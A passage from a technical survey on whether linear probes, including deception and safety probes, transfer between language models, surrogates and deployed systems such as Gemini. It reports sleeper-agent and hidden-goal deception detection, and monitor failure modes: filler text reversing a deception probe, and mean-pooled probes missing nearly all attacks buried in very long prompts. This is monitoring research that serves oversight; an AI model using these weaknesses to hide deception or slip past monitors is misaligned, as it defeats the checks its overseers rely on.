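On many questions about countries and occupations, the base probes did about as well as probes trained on the chat model. They often did much worse on political figures and invented names, where probes trained on the chat model frequently did poorly too. Some failures may come from differences between the models rather than from the probe, because the base and chat models can answer the same question differently. Shrivastava and Holtzman also used a lenient measure of success, the Pearson correlation, which is 1 whenever predictions and answers lie on a rising straight line. Adding 20 points to every prediction would not change the correlation, just as shifting every score equally does not change an AUC.

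The sleeper-agent experiment from the first section provides some evidence about deception. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic reports an AUC of 0.993 for a direction computed from two texts, a "yes" and a "no" answer to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" This figure does not measure transfer, because the direction was computed and tested on the same model. But Tsatsos quotes a remark from the post that such directions also worked well between sleeper agents with different hidden goals, as long as the agents shared a base model.

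Detection was probably easy in this case. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUC of 0.953, so triggered and ordinary prompts differed enough that even a random direction could separate them. Anthropic suspects that the training used to insert the hidden behaviour may have made the signal this strong, and naturally arising deception could be much harder to detect. Despite the strong signal, the directions did not transfer to sleeper agents built on a different base model.

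## Experiments that carry a probe to an independently trained model

The rotation argument predicts that a standard probe will fail on an independently trained model. Bakker and Louizos tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which come from different companies. Both models have 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, so a developer can apply one model's probe to the other without conversion. On multiple-choice trivia questions, probes moved this way had an average AUC of 0.480, compared with 0.966 on their own models. Probes for unsafe answers averaged 0.497 when moved.

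Most pairs of models also differ in width, so w and h have different numbers of coordinates. To reuse a probe, a developer has to give the two models common coordinates. Researchers do this either by fitting a linear map between the models or by describing each input by its relation to a fixed set of examples. Both methods use the target model's activations, but neither needs labelled examples from it.

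### Fitting a linear map between two models

Suppose a developer runs the same ordinary texts through both models and fits a matrix M and a shift c that predict the source model's activation from the target's:

h_source ≈ M h_target + c.

The source's probe can then score the prediction. This is equivalent to using a linear probe on the target with weights Mᵀw and offset w·c + b, as in Duan's repair for fine-tuned models, except that here M can be rectangular. In an example with a two-coordinate source, a three-coordinate target and no offsets, w is (1, 0.5) and M has rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 0). The target activation (0.2, 0.4, 0.6) maps to (0.8, 0.8), which scores 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. Applying the converted weights Mᵀw = (1, 1, 1) directly to the target activation gives the same score, 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2.

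Researchers call such a map between networks a stitch. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, trained stitches on general internet text. They fitted the maps in both directions at once and penalized any failure of an activation to return to its starting point after being mapped to the other model and back. They then trained probes on Pythia-70M for eight yes-or-no classification tasks and applied them, without retraining, to converted activations from Pythia-160M. These probes were about as accurate as probes trained on Pythia-160M itself.

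The probes worked even though the map was far from exact. When text passed through the early layers of Pythia-160M, then the map, then the later layers of Pythia-70M, the prediction error was 17% higher than Pythia-70M's own. As with quantization, only errors along the probe's direction affect its score.

However, Chen and colleagues stitched only models from the same family, with the same training data and tokenizer. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) ran a harder test in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, using three models from different companies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B). They fitted each map on 12,800 neutral, unlabelled texts from Wikipedia, then transferred probes for two concepts, whether an answer was true or false and whether a review was positive or negative.

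The target models' own probes had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98. Across all twelve combinations of source, target and concept, the transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the amount by which the target probes' AUC exceeded 0.5, the chance level. For a target probe at 0.97, that means an AUC of roughly 0.88 to 0.93. Sadeghi and Becker point out that AUC overstates how well the probes transferred here, because it flattens out near 1. The transferred probes kept 65% to 79% of the target probes' separation, d′.

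The maps explained 48% to 70% of the variation in activations on neutral sentences but only 13% to 47% on the test texts about the two concepts. Fitting the maps on texts closer to the monitoring task might therefore improve the transfer. Both concepts are properties of the text, as in Duan's repair test, so this experiment gives little evidence about properties of the model itself, such as whether it is lying.

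### Describing inputs by their angles to shared examples

The alternative avoids fitting a map for every pair of models. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, proposed choosing a fixed set of examples, called anchors, and replacing each activation with its similarities to the anchors' activations. Bakker and Louizos use angles. With anchors a₁ to a_k, input x becomes the list

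r(x) = (θ₁, …, θ_k), where θ_j = arccos( h(x)·h(a_j) / (‖h(x)‖ ‖h(a_j)‖) ).

The list has one number per anchor, whatever the model's width. The developer trains an ordinary linear probe on these lists.

Suppose activations have two coordinates and there are three anchors. In the source model the anchors' activations are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), and a new prompt has the activation (−1, 1). Its angles to the anchors are 135°, 90° and 45°. Suppose the target model's activations are the same but rotated 90° anticlockwise and doubled in length. The anchors become (0, 2), (−2, 2) and (−2, 0), and the prompt becomes (−2, −2). A standard probe with w = (0, 1) would score the prompt 1 on the source and −2 on the target. The angles are still 135°, 90° and 45°, so an anchored probe gives the same score on both.

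Angles change if every activation shifts by the same amount. Adding (2, 0) to all four source vectors changes the three angles to about 45°, 27° and 18°. Moschella and colleagues argue that networks commonly include normalization steps that centre the activations, but a residual stream need not be centred.

An early experiment compared FastText and Word2Vec, two older systems that assign a vector to each English word. The vectors for the same word in the two systems had an average cosine similarity of 0.01. Describing each word by its similarity to 300 anchor words raised the average to 0.86.

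Bakker and Louizos join the activations from all of a language model's layers end to end into one vector g(x), so a developer doesn't have to decide which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another. They then measure the angle between g(x) and the vector g(a_j) for each anchor a_j. For Llama-3.1-8B, this reduces 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 coordinates to a few hundred angles. Since they join the raw activations, the inner product g(x)·g(a_j) is a plain sum over layers, and layers whose activations have larger norms count for more. The resulting probe was about as accurate as a standard one on the model it was trained on.

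### How well anchored probes transfer

For trivia and safety monitoring, Bakker and Louizos used six chat models: two Llama models (3 and 8 billion parameters), three Qwen models (3, 4 and 7 billion) and Mistral-7B. For mathematics they used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, OLMo-3-7B and Gemma-3-12B. They used each model in turn as the target for probes from the others.

The trivia probes read the last token of a multiple-choice question and predicted the correct option. The safety probes predicted whether Llama Guard, a separate classifier, would label the model's own answer as unsafe. The mathematics probes read the first 128 tokens of a solution and predicted whether the final answer would be right. This table gives AUC, with the two-option version of each trivia set:

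| Task | Target's own standard probe | Target's own anchored probe | Transferred, average over sources | Transferred, selected source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.725 | 0.731 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.962 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| BeaverTails (unsafe answers) | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 |
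| Toxic-chat (unsafe answers) | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 |
| MATH (correct solutions) | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 |

To select a source for the last column, they tested each candidate probe on the other source models and took the best one, without using any labels from the target. Averaged within each type of task, the selected probes kept 91% of the above-chance AUC of the target's own anchored probes for correct trivia answers, 88% for mathematics and 85% for safety. Results varied a lot between datasets, with almost no loss on MMLU and SciQ but only 59% kept on TruthfulQA.

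Most of the TruthfulQA loss came from one target, Llama-3.2-3B. Probes from the other five models had an average AUC of 0.464 on it, although its own probe worked well. Llama-3.2-3B was also the least accurate of the six models on these questions, at 55.8%. Across all trivia sets and targets, probes from other models worked better on models that answered correctly more often, with a rank correlation of 0.976.

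This pattern suggests that the transferred probes may mostly detect which option the model is about to choose. A probe that detected only that would identify the correct answer as often as the model does, so its AUC would roughly equal the model's accuracy. The six models' average accuracy was 95.8% on SciQ, 87.4% on MMLU and 68.8% on TruthfulQA, the same order as the transferred AUCs. Probes that Bakker and Louizos trained to predict the model's own choice also transferred almost perfectly, with AUCs of 0.97 or higher. If so, the near-perfect results on MMLU and SciQ show that models represent an upcoming answer in similar ways, but they are weaker evidence about whether models represent truth in similar ways. The mathematics result doesn't have this problem, because the probe has no options to choose from.

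Bakker and Louizos also tested whether the models arrange the anchors similarly, as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis suggests. They hid the anchors' identities and tried to match 600 anchors between two models using only the distances among them. They matched 20.7% correctly, compared with 0.16% expected by chance. A safety probe that used this imperfect matching still had an average AUC of 0.790, compared with 0.832 when the identities were known and 0.548 with random matches. The models therefore share some structure, and a probe can use it even when most anchors are mismatched.

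### Safety monitoring

The recall figures for the safety results are less reassuring than the AUCs. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the targets' own anchored probes caught 82% of unsafe answers on BeaverTails and 66% on Toxic-chat. The transferred probes caught 55% and 48% on average, and 64% and 53% with a selected source. A monitor on real traffic would need a far lower false-positive rate. Like Duan's recall figures, these results depend on setting a new threshold for each target.

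The BeaverTails figures are also imprecise because each test set had only 200 prompts, and the models gave unsafe answers to between 2% and 12% of them, or about 4 to 24. Still, some of the differences look too large to be noise. The Llama-3.1-8B probe had an AUC of 0.829 on Mistral-7B, but the Mistral-7B probe had an AUC of 0.429 on Llama-3.1-8B, slightly worse than guessing. Probes transferred only a little better within model families than between them, with average AUCs of 0.849 and 0.808.

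For a further test, Bakker and Louizos chose the source probes first and then applied them to three models from outside the six:

| Target | BeaverTails, transferred | BeaverTails, own probe | Toxic-chat, transferred | Toxic-chat, own probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.792 | 0.951 | 0.876 | 0.896 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.630 | 0.856 | 0.726 | 0.869 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.575 | 0.852 | 0.669 | 0.731 |

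Trivia probes transferred well to all three models, so good transfer on one task doesn't guarantee it on another.

Deployment usually changes the prompts as well as the model. When the dataset changed along with the model, selected probes still had an AUC of 0.705 after moving from MATH to a set of simpler maths problems. Moving from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat, which contains real conversations, reduced the AUC to 0.651.

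### A silent probe is not evidence of absence

Transfer failed most clearly in mathematics, where probes from the four source models had an AUC of 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, which is close to guessing. When Bakker and Louizos trained a linear probe on GPT-OSS itself, it reached 0.787. The model's activations therefore did contain information about whether a solution would be correct, but the probes trained on other models did not detect it reliably. GPT-OSS was the only model in this test with a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through a few of many specialized modules. That design may have contributed to the failure, but GPT-OSS differs from the other models in many other ways.

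An auditor using the transferred probe would see scores that looked ordinary. On a safety task, the same failure could produce very few flags, and the auditor might conclude that the model rarely behaves badly. But the model might instead represent the bad behaviour differently from the source model, and the auditor couldn't tell which was true from unlabelled scores.

Bakker and Louizos tested whether a developer could predict from unlabelled data whether a probe will transfer. They measured how similarly two models arrange the anchors and compared this similarity with the AUC of transferred probes. Across 90 combinations of models, datasets and random seeds, the correlation was only 0.15, and its uncertainty range included zero.

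The auditor therefore needs some examples in which the target model is known to show the behaviour, although transfer was supposed to avoid the need to collect labelled examples. If the probe misses them, a negative reading on other examples is not evidence that the behaviour is absent. If the probe detects them, the auditor has evidence that it works for behaviour of that kind, though perhaps not for subtler forms. A new probe trained on the same examples can show that the information is present, as it did for GPT-OSS. If that probe also fails, the model may still represent the property in a way that a linear probe can't read.

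### Anchored probes after an update

An anchored probe can also serve a model that changes over time. In the refusal fine-tuning experiment described earlier, Bakker and Louizos compared standard probes with two anchored kinds, one that read a single layer and one that joined the six monitored layers. The anchors were the 315 prompts on which they trained the probes. The table gives the range of average AUC changes, in points on a 100-point scale, over four fine-tuning settings:

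| Model | Standard | Anchored, single layer | Anchored, six layers joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −8.0 to −9.8 | −4.0 to −7.4 | −3.3 to −4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −4.8 to −8.1 | −6.5 to −13.0 | −0.1 to −1.2 |

The joined probes lost much less than the standard ones, and quantization reduced their AUC by at most 0.3 points. However, the single-layer anchored probes did worse than standard probes on the larger model. This suggests much of the benefit comes from combining layers, since a fault in any one layer has less influence. A standard probe on the six joined layers would show how much the angles add, but the experiment didn't include one.

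After the update, the developer can keep the original model's activations for the anchors or recompute them with the new model. If fine-tuning had only rotated the residual stream, recomputing them would have repaired the probe completely, because the activations for prompts and anchors would have rotated together. Recomputing did help single-layer probes on Qwen2.5-7B, where the worst loss fell from 13.0 points to 6.7. But it made some joined probes worse, and on Qwen2.5-3B one loss grew from 3.6 points to 6.5. Fine-tuning must therefore also have changed the angles between prompts.

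### Deception probes in the Rift study

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) tested whether a deception probe can move between model families, using three small models: Qwen2.5-1.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters). Nyoma asked each model about 24 facts from geography, science and history, requesting an honest answer or, through a role-play instruction, a false one. The probe's inputs were the cosine similarities between each activation and the activations for 48 neutral anchor prompts, taken at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

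Probes trained on one family and tested on another had AUCs between 0.87 and 0.98, averaging 0.933. All the role-play instructions used the same template, so a probe could have detected the template rather than the lies. Nyoma therefore added a second source of lies, a bluffing game in which the model had to make the user believe something false. When both the family and the type of instruction changed, the average AUC was 0.821.

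The prompts that asked for lies were also longer than the honest ones. Nyoma controlled for this by adding meaningless filler to the honest prompts until the lengths matched. Transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 still worked, with AUCs of 0.87 to 0.90. Transfer involving Phi-3 failed, and the AUC of the Qwen probe on Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. The probe therefore ranked nearly all the honest answers as more deceptive than the lies, so a monitor that relied on it would pass the lies as honest.

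Nyoma suspects that the filler itself disturbed Phi-3. With the filler, Phi-3's honest and lying prompts were about 0.35 apart in the anchor coordinates, compared with about 0.10 for the other models. The experiment can't show whether this disturbance or the probe's reliance on prompt length explains the result, so Nyoma treats Phi-3 as unresolved. Under either explanation, adding meaningless text to a prompt reversed the probe's classifications.

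The probe may also detect the instruction to lie rather than the lie itself. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) examined cases in which a model was given a deceptive system prompt but still answered correctly. Probes scored these cases like successful lies, with AUCs of 0.999 and 0.998 respectively on a 4-billion-parameter model. In Nyoma's experiment, both the role-play and the bluffing game told the model to say something false, so changing the template doesn't rule out this explanation. The probe may have transferred because the models share a representation of such an instruction, which would be missing if a model deceived someone on its own initiative.

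### Transfer to much larger models

The independently trained targets in these experiments had at most 20 billion parameters. Bakker and Louizos also tested probes from smaller Llama models on one larger target, Llama-3.1-70B. On two-option MMLU questions, a probe trained on the 1-billion-parameter model had an AUC of 0.948 on the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained directly on the larger model. A probe moved from the 70-billion-parameter model to the 1-billion-parameter one had an AUC of 0.505.

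The small model's probe had an AUC of only 0.682 on its own model. It worked far better on a model that answers more questions correctly, which again fits the idea that it detects the option the model is most likely to choose. A developer could still save money by training such a probe on the small model. But the result covers one task within one model family, and it doesn't show how a safety probe would transfer to a much larger model from another company.

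Model size also limits which properties a developer can probe. Training a probe on a small model requires examples in which that model has the property, and small models may rarely or never do some of the things that people worry about in large ones. When Nyoma put social pressure on a small Qwen model without telling it to lie, it gave a false answer on only 1 of 27 facts that it could otherwise state correctly. One example is far too few to train a probe on uninstructed lies, and no choice of anchors or linear map can supply more.

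## Reading an open model in place of a closed one

The methods in the previous section all need the target model's activations, which the makers of closed models such as GPT and Gemini don't give to outsiders. An outsider can still run an open model on the same text and probe that model. People do this for different purposes:

- Surrogate reading. An auditor reads an open surrogate model and treats the result as evidence about the closed model's internal state. This works only if the two models process the text in similar ways.
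- Sidecar probes. A company runs a second model, called a sidecar, beside its main one and uses a probe on the sidecar to classify text. The probe has to classify the text correctly, but the main model's internals don't matter.
- Replay. A researcher saves the requests that a served model received and runs them through the same model's published weights to reconstruct its activations. This needs open weights and an exact record of the text.

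### Meta's comparison of eleven models

*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, measured how well one model can stand in for another. It covered four Llama models, four Qwen models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The researchers ran five of the Llama and Qwen models themselves and treated the other three, along with the GPT and Gemini models, as closed. They had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because those models' interfaces don't return token probabilities.

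Their main test was BoolQ, a set of 3,270 short passages, each with a true-or-false question. For each prompt x they computed the log-odds

ℓ(x) = log P(true) − log P(false),

which is positive if the model leans towards "true". An outsider can calculate this from the token probabilities, but it is also a linear reading of the model's activations. If z is the final activation after normalization and v is the difference between the model's output vectors for "true" and "false", then ℓ = z·v. In effect, every language model comes with this one linear probe built in.

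They then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time, a procedure called input ablation, and measured the change. The attribution of sentence i is

Δℓ(x, i) = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x without i).

Two models can give the same answer but have different attributions. For example, a passage might include a sentence saying that a bridge carries trains, and two models might both answer "true" with log-odds of 4. When that sentence is removed, the first model's log-odds drop to −1, so the sentence's attribution is 5. The second model learned about the bridge in training, so its log-odds drop only to 3 and the attribution is 1.

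Each fidelity measure is a squared correlation, r², which is 1 if the two models' values have an exact linear relation and 0 if they have no linear relation. In the table, S is the surrogate, T is the target, Δz is the change in the final activation when a sentence is deleted, and α is the average attention from the last token to a sentence.

| Fidelity | Formula | Median on BoolQ | Pairs of models |
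|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | r²(ℓ_S, ℓ_T) | 0.718 | All |
| Attribution | r²(Δℓ_S, Δℓ_T) | 0.451 | All |
| Mechanistic: attention | r²(α_S, α_T) | 0.904 | Open only |
| Mechanistic: size of change | r²(‖Δz_S‖, ‖Δz_T‖) | 0.843 | Open only |
| Mechanistic: direction of change | r²(cos(Δz_S, v_S), cos(Δz_T, v_T)) | 0.201 | Open only |
| Cross-level | r²(α_S, Δℓ_T) | 0.002 | Open surrogate, any target |

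For an open surrogate and a closed target, the medians were 0.669 for prediction and 0.404 for attribution. Both would be 1 if a single linear map converted the surrogate's activations into the target's and matched their v directions. The results therefore rule out an accurate map of that kind, but not a looser similarity.

### Why similar internals can be uninformative

The open models attended to nearly the same sentences, but a surrogate's attention explained only 0.2% of the variation in another model's attributions. Two models can respond to a text in similar ways even if that response has little to do with the answer. For example, the number of words in each sentence would have an r² of 1 between any two models, but it can't be used to tell which sentences support "true".

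The size of the change in activations illustrates this. The attribution breaks down into

Δℓ = ‖Δz‖ ‖v‖ cos(Δz, v),

so a large change has no effect on the answer if it is perpendicular to v. Deleting an instruction from the system prompt moves every model's activations a long way but barely changes the answer. When Chlenski and colleagues shuffled one model's values among sentences with the same role and position in the prompt, the r² fell only from 0.843 to 0.681. Most of the agreement therefore came from the layout of the prompt. On the passage sentences alone, the r² was 0.599 and shuffling reduced it to 0.046, so the models do agree to some extent about the content.

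They call the overall pattern an "access-validity inversion". Attention agreed best between models but predicted the effects of deletions worst. An auditor needs access to the internals to read attention, while anyone who can see token probabilities can measure the effects of deletions directly.

The figure of 0.002 understates how useful attention is. Attention is never negative, while an attribution can have either sign, so a straight line is bound to fit badly. When the sign is ignored, a surrogate's attention explained 20% of the variation in the size of another model's attributions, or 14% on passage sentences. On those sentences, the size of the change in the surrogate's activations explained 42.5%. A surrogate's internals can therefore roughly indicate which sentences matter to the target, but not which answer those sentences support.

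The gap between prediction and attribution fidelity should also be interpreted cautiously, because much of the 0.718 prediction fidelity comes from models giving the same answers. Among questions whose correct answer is "true", prediction fidelity was 0.498 and attribution fidelity was 0.428. Among those whose correct answer is "false", the figures were 0.407 and 0.429. Still, the attribution fidelity of 0.45 is well below the limit set by noise, which was 0.913 even for the two models whose results varied most between runs.

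### A surrogate is least useful when the target fails

Chlenski and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with its surrogate, Qwen2.5-14B, on individual prompts. They measured how often the same passage sentence most influenced both models. On the third of prompts where Qwen's answer rested most heavily on one sentence, the models matched 82% of the time. Choosing the sentence that shares the most words with the question matched GPT-4o 63% of the time, and a random choice would have matched 29%. On the remaining prompts, Qwen matched GPT-4o 47% of the time.

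The surrogate, Qwen, did much worse on errors it didn't share. Across the six closed targets, when Qwen made the same mistake as the target, the two models' most influential sentences matched in 66% to 80% of cases. When the target was wrong but Qwen answered correctly, they matched in only 40% to 49%, even though Qwen's own answer depended heavily on one sentence. This is a serious problem for auditors, who mostly want to understand the closed model's failures.

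Changing the system prompt can also make the models' outputs diverge. On ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, the experimenters replaced the system prompt and measured how far each model's log-odds shifted. The average r² between models' shifts was at most 0.092. Even for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, whose log-odds themselves had an r² of 0.84, it was no higher than 0.095. A surrogate that matches the target in testing may therefore stop matching it once an operator adds different instructions.

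The match can also go out of date. Gemini returned identical outputs in five repeat runs, but its attributions correlated at only 0.925 with those from about two months earlier, because the hosted model had changed.

### What carries over to safety probes

Chlenski and colleagues tested attributions on classification tasks, not safety probes. Log-odds are also unusually easy to check, because the target returns its own value for every prompt and an auditor can compare it with the surrogate's. A closed model returns no such number for "I am deceiving the user". The work still supports checking a surrogate on the same property as the claim, since good agreement on answers or attention is a poor substitute.

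In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test by training probes to predict, from activations at the end of a question, whether a model would answer it correctly. They trained some probes on the model's own activations and others on a different model's, always using the first model's results as the labels. The models were versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

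On ordinary test sets, the outside probes were about as good as the model's own for two of the three models on factual questions and for all three on mathematics. But any two models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so an outside probe can do well by detecting that a question is hard. Ashuach and colleagues therefore also compared the probes on questions that exactly one of the two models got right. On those questions, probes on a model's own activations did consistently better than outside probes on factual questions, but no better on mathematical ones.

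The advantage was small, at 0.015 to 0.034 of AUC on two of the three factual datasets when a 32-billion-parameter model was added as another outside reader. Both kinds of probe were also close to guessing on these questions. For Gemma on one dataset, the reported figures imply an AUC of about 0.53 for its own probe and 0.50 for the best outside one. This makes it hard to say how much a model's activations reveal about its correctness that another model's don't. In a related experiment without probes, *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama-3-70B's correctness better than Llama-3-70B predicted its own.

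These results suggest that a surrogate can detect difficulties that most models share. They give little reason to trust it on behaviour specific to one model, such as a hidden goal that a developer accidentally trained into that model.

### Sidecar probes classify the text

Whether a message contains a phone number does not depend on which model reads it. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, relies on this to find personal information in messages to its AI agents and remove it before further processing. Goodfire, an interpretability company, helped to build the system and describes it in *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*. Llama-3.1-8B runs beside the main model, and a probe on Llama labels each token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these.

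For privacy reasons, the developers trained the probe on invented messages, although it would have to work on real ones in English and Japanese. They first tried probes on the raw activations, but probes on the features of a sparse autoencoder generalized much better to real messages. They also split messages into pieces of at most 128 tokens, partly because the norm of the activations grows with the length of the context, which can make a probe less reliable.

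The probe reached an F1 score of 96%, where F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. The same Llama model scored only 51% when prompted to find the personal information. Large models did about as well as the probe when the developers prompted them, but cost 10 to 500 times as much. A much smaller text classifier, fine-tuned for the task, matched the probe's recall on exact matches and beat it on partial ones, so activations weren't essential for this task. Goodfire's main argument for the probe is that a company already running a sidecar can add more probes at almost no extra cost.

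A probe on an open model can also check a closed model's answers. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) gave an open model a set of documents, a question and a finished answer, and trained a linear probe to detect answers with claims that the documents don't support. The dataset had 15,090 labelled answers from six models, including GPT-4. On new answers, the probe's AUC was between 0.879 and 0.894, depending on which of four open models was probed. Asking the same four models directly gave AUCs of only 0.418 to 0.728. Leaving the answers of one of the six models out of the training data changed the probe's AUC by about 0.02 at most.

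The choice of reader seems to matter little for detecting hallucinations. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, 2026) compared seven readers, the largest eighteen times the size of the smallest, and their AUCs differed by only 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. This makes sense if the evidence is in the documents and the answer, where any competent reader can find it.

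Even attention can be informative when the question is about the text. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) used attention to predict whether a model's output visibly reflects each value that a program inserts into the prompt, such as a user's query. They ran each of four open models on the others' recorded prompts and outputs. On average, predictions from another model's attention scored only 0.4 points lower, on a 100-point F1 scale, than predictions from the attention of the model that produced the output.

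The two studies measured different things, so this result need not contradict Meta's finding about attention. People or models can judge whether an output reflects an input by reading both, but an attribution depends on how one particular model would have answered without a sentence. Xu and colleagues also gave their classifier separate measurements from every attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention module). Averaging the heads within each layer lowered the classifier's performance by 6.6 to 13.7 points, and Meta averaged all heads across all layers.

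A company can keep its sidecar fixed while it updates the main model, so those updates don't make the probe stale. But the probe still depends on the sidecar's configuration. When Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally ran their open models in a different number format from the one used in training, the AUC fell by 0.02 to 0.16. The largest drop is far worse than the typical loss from quantization in Duan's benchmark. The probe's default threshold also works less well when unsupported claims are rare. On answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, about 10% of which contained unsupported claims, the F1 score at that threshold was about 40%, compared with 76% overall.

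### Replaying saved requests

If the served model has open weights, a researcher can reconstruct that model's own activations. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) does this in a study of AI agents that other agents pressure into revealing secrets. The agents used Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b through commercial providers, which returned text but no activations. Raghav saved every prompt, later ran each one once through the published weights without generating any text, and stored the activations.

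To check the replay, Raghav fed the agents' actual replies through the same weights and counted how often a token was among the replayed model's five most likely choices. The rate was about 99.8% for Qwen3-32B, over the first 64 tokens of each reply, and about 99% for gpt-oss-20b. Raghav notes that this does not prove the replay matches the provider's computation token for token. For example, the provider served Qwen3-32B in an 8-bit format.

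The check should catch a completely different model or a badly garbled prompt, but it is probably too lenient to catch a quantized or lightly fine-tuned copy. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 4-bit quantization changed the most likely token at 8% to 13% of positions, but the original token would usually stay in the top five. A stricter check would also include the score for a deliberately altered copy of the weights.

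The prompt must match too, including the formatting that a provider adds around messages and tool results. For gpt-oss-20b, Raghav's reconstructed prompt was within one token of the provider's count for 6,598 of 6,672 requests to the main provider, but for only 18 of 313 requests to a second one. Raghav kept and marked those requests. Such differences could affect a probe that reads the last prompt token, since the last few tokens are often formatting.

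Replay with the right weights and text avoids the differences in wording that caused most of the changed verdicts in Khatri's experiments. Only its developer can replay a closed model. A later section covers how replay can also help verify which model produced an output.

### A test for the claim

The case for relying on another model's activations depends on whether the claim is about the text or about the model that wrote it. One test is to imagine two different models that receive the same prompt and write exactly the same answer. If the claim has to be true of both or of neither, it is about the text. A sidecar probe can assess claims of this kind, such as "this answer contains a phone number" or "this answer contradicts the document".

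Text alone does not always show whether the model that wrote it is lying. Imagine that two models both write that the Eiffel Tower is 300 metres tall. One is mistaken, while the other has learned that the height is 330 metres and is deceiving the user. If a third model reads the two answers, its activations are the same for both because the text is identical, so a probe on those activations gives both the same score. However good the probe is, it must misclassify one of the two writers.

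A text can still contain clues about the model that wrote it. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. A model can often report its own temperature correctly, but a different model can infer it equally well from the generated text, so a correct report does not show private knowledge. An auditor who uses a surrogate to infer a target model's state from its text should test the surrogate on labelled examples from the target, including cases where the two models behave differently. If the state leaves no trace in the text, the auditor needs the target's own activations.

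## What is known from probes in deployed systems

Companies that serve closed models don't need a surrogate, because they can read the model's own activations while it handles a request. Google DeepMind has added probes to versions of Gemini that the public uses. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind these probes and shows that a probe can miss nearly every attack even when it reads the model it is meant to monitor.

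### The purpose of the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Training a model to refuse such requests doesn't reliably stop people who try to get around it, so companies add monitors. A second language model can read every conversation, but one as capable as the first could double the cost of the service. The best Gemini probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model monitor.

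Requests for help with cyberattacks are hard for any monitor to identify because an attacker's question about a security flaw can look much like one from the engineer who has to fix it. Both also resemble ordinary programming requests, which are extremely common.

The probes read one layer in the middle of the model. Many of the probes in earlier experiments used only the last token, but these read every token of the prompt and have to combine the results into one score. Kramár and colleagues compared several ways to do this:

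- A mean probe scores every token with the same weights w and takes the average.
- An exponential moving average (EMA) probe goes through the prompt in order. At each token, its running score becomes half the new token's score plus half the previous running score. The final score is the highest value it reaches.
- An attention probe passes each activation through a small neural network and takes a weighted average, with learned weights that let some tokens count far more than others.
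- A MultiMax probe takes the highest score that any token reaches. It does this separately for several learned scoring rules, called heads, and adds up the results.
- A rolling attention probe computes a weighted average for every stretch of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest one.

They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, it tried about 2,500 probe designs and independently arrived at designs similar to MultiMax.

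### From short prompts to long ones

Kramár and colleagues trained the probes only on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, except in one comparison. They then chose each probe's threshold using only short prompts, weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack because real attacks are rare.

The long test prompts were close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. Kramár and colleagues made them by combining a request with code from public software projects. They placed the harmful requests at the beginning, at the end or just before the last project.

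| Monitor | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 1.05% | 13.69% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 9.98% | 0.0% | 87.88% |
| EMA probe | 1.01% | 11.37% | 13.55% | 1.73% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.3% | 15.31% | 7.76% | 0.4% |
| Rolling attention probe | 0.7% | 8.58% | 1.23% | 3.03% |
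| AlphaEvolve's final probe | 0.1% | 9.74% | 1.72% | 4.76% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 9.40% | 1.17% | 1.34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 0.3% | 8.58% | 0.7% | 6.06% |

The mean probe flagged about 86% of short attacks but only 0.87% of long ones. It also flagged 0.5% of ordinary long prompts, so a flag on a long prompt was almost no evidence of an attack.

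The failure comes from averaging scores over all the tokens in a prompt. Suppose each token of a harmful request scores 4, each ordinary token scores −1, and the threshold is 0. If 100 of a prompt's 200 tokens are harmful, the average is 1.5 and the probe flags the prompt. If the same 100 tokens are in a prompt of 900,000, the average is −0.999 and the probe does not flag it.

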